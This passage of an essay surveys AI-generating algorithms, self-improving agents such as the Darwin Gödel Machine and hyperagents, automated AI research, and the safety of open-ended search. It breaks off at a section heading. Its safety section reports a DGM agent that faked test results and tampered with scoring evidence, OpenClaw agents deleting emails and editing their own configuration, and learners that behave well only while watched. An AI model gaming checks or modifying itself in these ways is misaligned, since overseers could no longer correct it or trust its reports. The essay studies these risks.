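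On this view, an AI-GA that uses a language model doesn't have to repeat evolution. The model can already write code for new environments, judge which ones look interesting, as in OMNI, and control an agent that tries them. The outer loop then starts from something close to human knowledge instead of random weights. When Clune announced his company Recursive in May 2026, he presented it as the continuation of his 2019 paper.

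Starting an AI-GA from a pretrained model is sensible engineering, but it is a large change to the proposal. The 2019 paper describes an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch", although it does allow some building blocks and data from the internet. With a pretrained model, it will be unclear how much of the AI-GA's success comes from human text. The best evidence for the outer loop would be abilities that keep growing well after the text has stopped helping.

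### Models that set their own problems

Some training methods from 2025 and 2026 try to produce that kind of growth. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), one language model writes short programming problems and also solves them. To solve a problem, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer, so no person has to label anything.

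The model earns reward both for solving problems correctly and for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposal earns 1 − p, except that a problem it never solves earns 0. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. This rule resembles the difficulty limits in POET, but it favors the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve.

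Starting from a trivial program that returns its input, the method raised average scores in mathematics and coding by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training, because the models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

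Absolute Zero's results also depended on the choice of model. The best came from the Qwen2.5 family, while a Llama model gained only about 3 points. Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding a mathematical Qwen2.5 model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Much of the improvement in such experiments may therefore come from bringing out skills the model already had.

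Without an interpreter, checking answers becomes the main difficulty. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model sets mathematics problems and another solves them, taking its own most common answer as correct. Scores improved, but the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder. *SPICE* (2025) reduces the difficulty by letting the problem-setter read documents that the solver cannot see. The answers then come from real text, which is similar to how Clune had proposed keeping generated tasks relevant to the human world.

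Companies also generate whole environments. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used an automated system to build over 1,800 small environments with tools, tasks and programs that check the results. This brings a form of the third pillar into the training of a leading model, although people decided what kinds of environment to build and designed the system that built them.

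Generated data can also help before a model has read any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict patterns on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells change according to their neighbors. A small random network set the rule for each sequence, so the transformer had to infer it from context. The researchers excluded trivial patterns by keeping only those that were hard enough to compress. The models trained on 164 million tokens of this data, then on text as usual.

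Early practice on the patterns improved the models' predictions of text by up to 6% and helped more than early training on ten times as much ordinary text. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. For the largest model, the patterns made up under 0.2% of all training data. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most of the training on synthetic data and use a small amount of text to teach meaning. That would be much closer to an AI-GA, but their experiments are far from that goal.

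### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton make the general argument for moving beyond human data. They argue that models have used most of the high-quality data that people can supply in mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation cannot produce insights no person has had. They conclude that agents need a source of data that improves as they do, and that they can get it by acting in the world.

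Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over years instead of in short conversations, to act through more than text, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. They want rewards to come from the consequences of what an agent does. For instance, a person who eats a cake gives better information about the recipe than a rater who only reads it.

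Like Clune's approach, this program relies on learning from experience, but it mostly uses the existing world, while Clune wants an algorithm to invent environments. Using the existing world may avoid the question of which invented tasks are worth learning. But real experience is slow, because a laboratory or a business cannot run at a thousand times its normal speed.

Sutton took a harder line in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, arguing that language models are the wrong starting point because they learn to imitate people and have no goal in the world. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution prepared its brain, and Karpathy calls training on text "our crappy evolution",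 a practical way to get a similar head start.

Karpathy's reply is convincing about engineering. It also explains why language models are a poor test of an AI-GA, since they begin with the head start that an AI-GA was supposed to produce. Byrnes had a different objection to Silver and Sutton, arguing that they had no workable plan for giving such agents safe goals.

### What would count against the thesis?

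Critics may fairly ask what could count against Clune's thesis if both GPT-3 and its possible replacements can count as support for it. His 2019 paper does not define general intelligence. He expects hybrids of the different paths and admits that it will often be hard to say which path a project belongs to. He also says that if the manual path turns out to need only a few simple principles, "true unification would validate" the AI-GA approach, so even this success for the rival path would count as support for his own.

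The charge is fair for his claim that some AI-GA can produce general intelligence. No failed experiment could refute it, because a larger one might still work. But his claims that an AI-GA will get there first and that it needs fewer hand-made building blocks could be proved wrong. The clause about unification applies only when a system learns everything from a few principles. A transformer trained with Adam doesn't meet that condition, because it learns its knowledge and its in-context algorithm but not its architecture or optimizer.

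A fair test would set a standard for general intelligence in advance, such as doing a named list of jobs as well as experienced workers. Evaluators would then determine who or what chose the architecture, the rule that changes the weights, and the training tasks of the first system that met the standard. An outer loop should get credit for a choice only if replacing that choice with the best human alternative makes the system clearly worse. Without this condition, Celo2 would count as a learned optimizer even in the comparison where its learned part added almost nothing to Muon.

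Clune's prediction would be right if outer loops had made all three choices and wrong if people had. Mixed results would support the pillars where outer loops made the choice, and the in-context algorithm should count as partial support for the second. By this test, GPT-3 is mainly a success for the manual path. Absolute Zero partly supports the third pillar, since the model chose its problems within formats that people had set. If today's best models already meet Clune's loose standard of being about as smart as people, his prediction about speed has probably failed.

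Clune has since given forecasts with dates. In July 2026, he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, *Der Spiegel*). These forecasts are easier to check, if someone defines "self-improving". The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the main gap is that AI cannot verify its own results. His first point raises the same question of who makes the choices, which is harder to answer once a language model proposes the next architecture and a person only approves it.

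## The Darwin Gödel Machine and automated AI research

AutoML-Zero could change programs at random because each trial took very little compute. In 2022 researchers began using language models to propose the changes, while still selecting programs by their results, as in evolution. Systems of this kind now rewrite their own code and run experiments on how to train other models.

*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI, used a language model to mutate programs in an evolutionary search. The model was trained on edits saved by programmers, each with a short message explaining it. Given a program and a message, it writes a plausible edit. Starting from a few hand-written examples, the search produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that build walking robots in a two-dimensional simulation. The original language model had not been trained on programs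 for this simulation.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) applied the idea to agents, which are programs that call a language model, often many times, and supply it with instructions and tools. One agent, called the meta agent, writes the code of new agents, tests them on a benchmark, and uses the results when it writes the next ones, but the meta agent itself never changes.

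Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) edits programs in any field where a computer can score the result. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the language model that writes AlphaEvolve's edits, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

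### From proof to experiment

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has much stricter requirements for changing its own code. It starts with one program that solves problems, another that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it should maximize. The machine makes a rewrite only after it finds a proof that the rewrite would bring more reward than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes waiting for any better rewrite, so as long as its axioms are correct, the machine won't make a change that helps now but blocks a larger gain later.

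The difficulty is finding such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and what it is working on. A tool that suits one setup may cause the model to make mistakes in another. No one knows how to write axioms that would prove whether the tool will help. The paper's system, the DGM, therefore tries each change and measures the result. Clune is one of the paper's two senior authors.

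Measuring whether a change helps is practical, but it doesn't protect against dead ends as the Gödel machine's proofs do. The DGM therefore explores many lines of development at once, as POET did.

### How the DGM works

Every agent in the DGM is a collection of Python code built around a language model. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration then has three steps:

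1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent's language model reads the logs of its benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. The parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The DGM tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

In a simplified version of how parents are chosen, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be the next parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, however badly it scored.

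Testing is expensive, so the DGM does it in stages. On SWE-bench, where an agent must fix real problems in open-source Python projects, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive go on to 200.

The mutations are far from random, because the parent reads a log of failed attempts before it proposes a change. Byrnes's estimate of 10 bits per round assumed that an outer loop learns only which candidate scored best. The log contains much more information than that, but using it requires the ability to interpret it, which the language model had learned from human text and code.

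### What the DGM achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but some closed commercial systems did better. On Polyglot, the DGM's agent scored far higher than Aider, which people had been developing and testing on that benchmark for over a year.

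The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but over seven points lower when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the full benchmark. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores normally overstates performance in this way. The SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat too high as well, because it comes from tasks that the search also used.

The new features were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a particular piece of text, and to make several attempts at a task and let a language model choose among them. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the final winner, produced at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

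Zhang and colleagues tested the two main parts of the design by removing them one at a time. In one version, the first agent wrote all the modifications, which is essentially ADAS. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off. The other version had no archive, so each working agent replaced the one before it, and a bad change made every later improvement harder. Both versions did worse than the full DGM. The first comparison matters more for the claim of self-improvement because it suggests that later agents had become better at modifying agents as well as at solving benchmark tasks.

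The improvements found on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the finished agent with o3-mini, it solved 33.0% of the tasks, compared with 23.0% for the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, partly because the first agent suited that model so poorly that it did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, but the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

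One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant fees for the use of the language models.

The weights of those models stayed frozen. The DGM also couldn't change how it chose parents, what it kept in the archive or how it scored agents. It improved the program around a language model. This falls under none of Clune's three pillars, because the DGM didn't change the network's architecture, learning rule or training tasks. In principle, an agent that can write any Python program could rewrite the code that trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because of the computation it would need.

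Others have since varied the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The DGM's procedure for turning test results into an instruction for the next change is also fixed. People wrote it for coding agents, and it works because fixing software and modifying an agent are both programming, so progress at one brings progress at the other. Getting better at writing poetry, by contrast, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

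Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single program, and allowed the program to edit all of it. They then tried it on two jobs outside coding. In the first, an agent had to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In the second, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the reward was for walking forward, and in the final test it was for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. These are the median scores of five runs on the final tests:

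| System | Predicting acceptance | Designing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its procedure rewritten by people for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed procedure for proposing changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

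The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted is not statistically significant, but the result is still useful because they matched that version without anyone adapting them. On Polyglot, a benchmark that suited the original DGM, they improved about as much as it did. The zeros in the table make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0.0 on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored much higher.

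Some changes were to the improvement process itself. The program began to record scores across generations and keep notes for later versions. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 rejected too many papers and generation 64 was better balanced, and it proposed combining the two. In another, it wrote that a later correction had gone too far and the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such habits were useful elsewhere by moving the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 attempts to build a good grader. The original version of that part had a median score of 0.0. The evolved version reached 0.630, and it still reached 0.620 when it had to start from the original task-solving code, which showed that the skill was in the part that proposes changes.

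This is better evidence of learning to improve than the DGM provided, but the advantage did not last. When all parts of the programs could change and the search ran for 200 iterations, programs that started with the evolved habits reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. If improvements compounded, the gap should have widened. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the choice of parents and the scoring remained fixed in these experiments too.

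### Recursive's first results

Clune's company, Recursive, wants to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. Four of its employees were among Clune's co-authors on the DGM, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by one of its investors. In June 2026 the company published results from a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the outcome to choose what to try next. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports three records:

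- **NanoChat.** The task is to train the best possible small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor. The measure is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text. Recursive lowered it from 0.9372 to 0.9109.
- **NanoGPT speedrun.** Here the aim is to train a small language model to a fixed level as fast as possible. The time fell from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- **SOL-ExecBench.** This benchmark consists of 235 small programs for graphics processors, scored by how close they come to the hardware's estimated limit of 1. The average rose from 0.699 to 0.754.

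The first two are improvements of just under 3%, and the third closes 18% of the remaining gap. These gains are respectable because many people had already worked on the same problems. The previous NanoChat record came from a public project with several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents, and people had been competing on the speedrun for two years. To make the NanoChat comparison fair, Recursive first removed some minor reward hacks from the old record, then averaged its result over ten training runs.

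The company also started its system from a plain transformer trained with AdamW, without the refinements built into the NanoChat code. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive points out that the language models behind the system may already have learned the published tricks, so the system may not have rediscovered them independently.

The gains came from a combination of changes to NanoChat's architecture, optimizer, weight decay schedule, compiler settings and more. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the last few words. A machine thus carried out the second phase of Clune's manual path on a small scale. But the small models that Recursive trained were far too weak to carry out the next round of research, so the system was not improving itself. Richard Socher (2026) of Recursive, in a talk also called *First Steps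 Toward Automated AI Research*, similarly distinguishes self-improving systems from short optimization runs on NanoChat.

### New methods or careful experiments?

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a broader test. The company gave 18 leading models a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, and let them work alone in 153 runs, some longer than a week. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

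The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after one day and kept finding improvements for more than a week. Yet none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the ingredients that worked resembled ones in the literature.

Most models came up with similar ideas, but the best ones differed in how they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 combined changes that had each done harm alone and found some pairs that helped. In 42 runs, the agents noticed that the same program with the same random seed gave slightly different results each time, because graphics processors are not deterministic. This noise was smaller than the noise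 between seeds, so agents could detect smaller improvements by comparing recipes on one seed.

Prime Intellect doubts that methods found in such a contest would necessarily work at full scale. Speedruns may reward tinkering, but they can also produce new ideas. Muon, the optimizer that Celo2 could barely match, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. A community of enthusiasts produced it, and 153 runs of a few days each are few by comparison, so the fact that those runs found nothing like Muon is informative but not decisive.

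Agents have also done well on at least one open research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Anthropic's agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Like the speedruns, that problem has a clear score, which much of AI research lacks.

### What the companies report

Evidence on automation from inside the companies is broader but harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed public indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories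 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. The change was strikingly fast, even considering that Claude models graded Claude's contribution.

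If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Help with the remaining tasks would speed it up further. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is roughly consistent with this estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

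Deciding what to do next may be the hardest part of research to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic internally tested Claude on this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Google DeepMind was more reserved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI already wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article on the report. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive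 self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can be reconciled, because he was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be important to every project without changing the overall trend much. The report is the better evidence on speed because it compared progress with a measured trend.

### An AI-GA, or machine workers on the manual path?

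Automated AI research can reasonably be called an AI-GA. Its outer loop proposes learners and selects them by how well they learn. Code can express any architecture, learning rule or training environment, so a system that writes code could in principle work on all three pillars together, which no other project described so far has done. With more computing power, it can also run more experiments without waiting for a human idea. If the model it produces then conducts the next round of research, the process would improve its own ability to improve.

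The other answer is that the agents are still following the manual path Clune described, although he assumed people would do the work. They propose a change to an optimizer or an attention layer, test it, and try to combine it with earlier changes. They know which changes are worth trying because they have learned from human papers and code, and the result is another transformer with a somewhat better recipe.

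The second description fits the present evidence better. The DGM and hyperagents are structured like an AI-GA, in that they keep archives and allow unpromising steps, but neither changes how a network learns. Recursive's system does change this for models that train in minutes, by combining and refining the kinds of parts engineers already use.

If this is right, the manual path's second phase looks much easier than it did to Clune in 2019. Agents can test combinations nonstop for a week, and companies can run thousands of copies of them. The agents also let the manual path turn extra computing power directly into progress, an advantage Clune had claimed for AI-GAs.

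The two paths would merge if agents made a discovery that went into the next large model, and that model was then better at making discoveries. AlphaEvolve provided a small example of the first step when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. There appears to be no public measurement of the second step.

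## Safety and control of AI produced by open-ended search

The companies automating AI research hope for a model that is better than its predecessor at building the next one. Clune worried about something similar in 2019. He wrote that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people, and he gave four reasons to consider it more dangerous than the manual path.

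The first risk is a sudden jump in capability. Somebody might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and produce general AI from an experiment that had achieved little until then, and might realize it only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. The second risk is that the AI develops bad values. If simulated agents have to compete for survival, violence and deception may help them win, and a laboratory might run such a contest anyway if it believed this was the fastest route to general AI. The third risk is that nobody may understand the resulting AI, and the fourth is that the agents may suffer during the search.

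Nothing so far looks like a sudden jump in capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improved gradually, and the hyperagents' evolved habits gave them no clear lasting advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because Clune worries about a threshold that these small experiments may not have approached.

### Why he published anyway

Clune gave three reasons for publicizing a path he considered dangerous. First, he argued that technology has on balance done more good than harm, although he granted that this one might be an exception. Second, he thought it better for society to know about the path than for only a few experts to know. Third, he argued that if it is the fastest path, people will eventually take it, so they should prepare. He added that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision.

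The appeal to past technology is the weakest of these arguments. A good average outcome in the past is weak evidence about a technology whose worst outcome is the loss of everything, and Clune argues that even a 1% chance of a civilization-ending asteroid would justify acting now. The argument for openness is better, because the main ideas were already in print and the paper drew safety researchers' attention to them along with everyone else's.

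The argument from inevitability leaves out timing. Even if somebody is certain to build a technology, building it later gives safety research more time. Clune argued that the field was investing too little in AI-GAs, and if his paper changes that, they will arrive sooner. The argument also assumes that AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI. If large language models reach it first, society could have had general AI without taking the extra risk of AI-GAs.

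In 2026, after co-founding Recursive, Clune again argued that self-improving AI is inevitable, that its benefits, such as cures for all diseases, outweigh the risks, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. This is a reasonable motive for one researcher, whose absence would change little, but it is less convincing for a company that wants to build such AI quickly, because the company affects how soon it arrives as well as how carefully it is built. Clune also made a new argument, supported by some evidence, that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer.

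### Goals that the outer loop did not choose

Because an outer loop selects learners by what they do in training, it cannot directly select their goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines learners that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that best serve a goal represented inside them. That goal can differ from the outer loop's.

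Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. In every training maze, the door happens to be red. One possible agent heads for doors and another heads for red things. Both succeed in all 1,000 training mazes, so the outer loop can't distinguish them by reward, and more mazes of the same kind won't help. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will navigate just as skillfully to a chair. If a person or an environment generator had included blue doors in 50 of the training mazes, the second agent would have succeeded in only 950, and selection could have favored the first.

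Hubinger and colleagues also use a small model to show when such learners are likely to appear. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different solution. The outer loop has P bits of selection to spend, in roughly Byrnes's sense. It can spend them on ready-made habits, which it has to divide among the N situations, or on building a learner that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. If that learner costs f(x) bits to find, the total for each situation is

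(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, a learner that searches with x = 100 uses the whole budget and gives 100 bits per situation, however many situations there are. Habits alone give 200 bits per situation when there are 5 situations, but only 10 when there are 100. Varied environments, which Clune's third pillar is meant to supply, therefore favor learners that do their own optimizing. Variety can also expose a wrong goal, as in the blue door example, so its overall effect on safety is unclear.

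The first two pillars may also favor learners that run their own search. An outer loop that has to describe many networks compactly, as a genome describes a brain, may favor a general search procedure over a long list of fixed behaviors. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered the recurrent networks that learned to play slot machines the closest existing thing to such learners.

A particularly worrying case is a learner that behaves well only while selection lasts. Suppose the outer loop rewards reaching A, the learner's goal is to reach B, and the outer loop can modify the learner only during the first two of five episodes. If the learner goes to B at once, the outer loop changes it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. To behave this way, a learner must have a goal that extends beyond the next update, know roughly what the outer loop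 is selecting for, and expect the selection to end or see a way to escape it. A learner could meet the last condition even in an open-ended search, which has no planned end, because people will presumably take useful agents out of the search and put them to work.

The argument is speculative, as its authors acknowledge. It shows that good behavior in training does not determine a system's goal, but it gives little indication of how often that goal will be dangerous. The slot-machine players and AdA have learned procedures for learning, but nobody has shown that they contain a goal of their own in this sense.

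### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search makes it difficult even to say what an agent is supposed to do. They distinguish what the experimenter ideally wants, the incentives built into the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents develop. In ordinary machine learning the first two are close, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the built-in incentive is only a guess about what might lead to something good, much as evolution selected for survival and happened to produce intelligence. They compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

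Hubinger and colleagues cite people who choose not to have children as an example of agents departing from the goal that selected them. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that departing from that goal made possible nearly everything people value, including justice, art and the pursuit of knowledge. An agent that departs from its incentives might be a success. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every such departure as a failure, but it gives engineers little guidance. Whether artificial agents would depart in a direction people welcome may depend on whether there are moral truths that any rational mind would discover, which philosophers have not settled.

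Living things provide mixed evidence on how far people can steer an open-ended search. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring in software how far a search can be steered, for instance by splitting it into several copies with different random seeds and seeing how far they diverge. They made few confident recommendations.

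The later position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*) defines a system as open-ended if its products are novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always meet later ones that are harder to predict. They are learnable if an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A safety test passed today may therefore give no information about what the system makes next year.

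The conclusion is sound, but a system can be unpredictable without being dangerous. Clune's endless composer of music, for example, would satisfy the definition. The second half of the definition also gives some hope, because it implies that an observer who keeps learning can keep up. Sheth and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with a system running at full speed. They argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse. They illustrate this tradeoff but do not prove it, and it cannot hold everywhere, since a better monitor could make a system safer without slowing it down.

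The paper's practical examples come from OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that work on people's own computers and accounts. One agent began deleting its user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. These agents were not open-ended in the paper's sense, but the second case shows that even simple self-modification can invalidate a test made at the start.

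### What researchers have observed

Digital evolution has the longest record of unwanted solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts from over 50 researchers, selected from 90 submissions. In some, evolution raised the score in a way that missed the researcher's purpose. In others, it exploited an unknown bug in the simulator. Researchers usually discovered these problems when they looked at how a high-scoring solution worked, then fixed the bug and carried on. The remaining accounts describe more welcome surprises, such as solutions that experts had thought impossible or that resembled ones found in nature.

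The collection by Lehman and colleagues shows that the problem arises in many kinds of system, even when the evolved program has no intelligence. It cannot show how often the problem arises, because they picked the most striking stories. They also note that the only way to find out the result of many programs is to run them, so reading an evolutionary algorithm's code is a poor substitute for checking its output.

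A modern case comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have run tests it hadn't and invented the results. The DGM scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks, according to whether it invented results and whether it used its tools. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the fault and had interfered with the evidence the scoring program relied on, against explicit instructions.

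Zhang and colleagues found this by reading the change the agent had made to its code. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, which made cheating less frequent but did not stop it. Without intervention, the search would have built on the cheat, because the DGM favors high-scoring agents as parents. If two agents have the same number of children, one scoring 2.0 is about 20% more likely to be chosen as a parent than one scoring 1.67.

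Recursive also treats attempts to exploit a benchmark as a normal hazard. Its system must check each result for reward hacking and luck before counting it as progress. The company chose its three benchmarks partly because they have clear scores and people can harden the scoring programs against exploits. It described hacks on NanoChat as relatively easy to detect. Detection will be harder in research that has no agreed standard for a good result.

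### Which safeguards have been tested?

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and reported no harmful or malicious behavior. This was not much of a test of the safeguard, because nobody asked the agents to break out. The researchers also attributed the safety of the work partly to the limited abilities of the models available, and warned that larger versions could be unsafe. Isolation also does not prevent reward hacking, which occurred inside these environments.

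Human review and a traceable record have worked better, because together they exposed the cheating agent. The DGM's archive stores every change with its parent, and the changes were short, readable code. The experiment produced only one new agent per iteration, so people could inspect the interesting ones. A search that produced thousands a day would need automatic monitors that use little compute and pass doubtful cases on to better monitors, as Sheth and colleagues suggest. Changes to a network's weights would be much harder to read than changes to Python code.

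Limits on what the system may modify are effective only if they cover everything the evaluation depends on. The DGM's agents could not edit the scoring program, but they could edit the code that produced the evidence it scored. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that can halt the rest of the system and that no agent can modify, but they have not tried it. Sheth and colleagues propose limiting how much each product may differ from the last. This would make review easier but would exclude some of the leaps that open-ended search is supposed to make.

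A fixed evaluator will probably fall behind a system that keeps improving, so Sheth and colleagues want evaluators that develop along with it. Clune points to related work that he and others at Recursive have done, including Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model looks for surprising abilities and failures. Such methods find real weaknesses in finished models, but it is harder to evaluate a system that is still changing, and an evaluator that changes with it would also need checking.

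The DGM experiment was also a small test of making safety a selection criterion, since an agent that invents test results is unsafe to rely on. It produced one partial improvement and one faked improvement. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues raised a further weakness of selecting for safety. A search has to try a candidate before it can reject it, and rejecting a sufficiently dangerous candidate after the trial is too late. They proposed a benchmark in which an algorithm must find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

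Researchers disagree somewhat about when safety work should happen. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for working on safety and open-endedness together, because the right solutions may depend on how the system is built. Sheth and colleagues want safety to come before deployment. The two positions are compatible if researchers study the systems in isolation first, but commercial pressure may leave little time between study and deployment.

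### How much riskier than the manual path?

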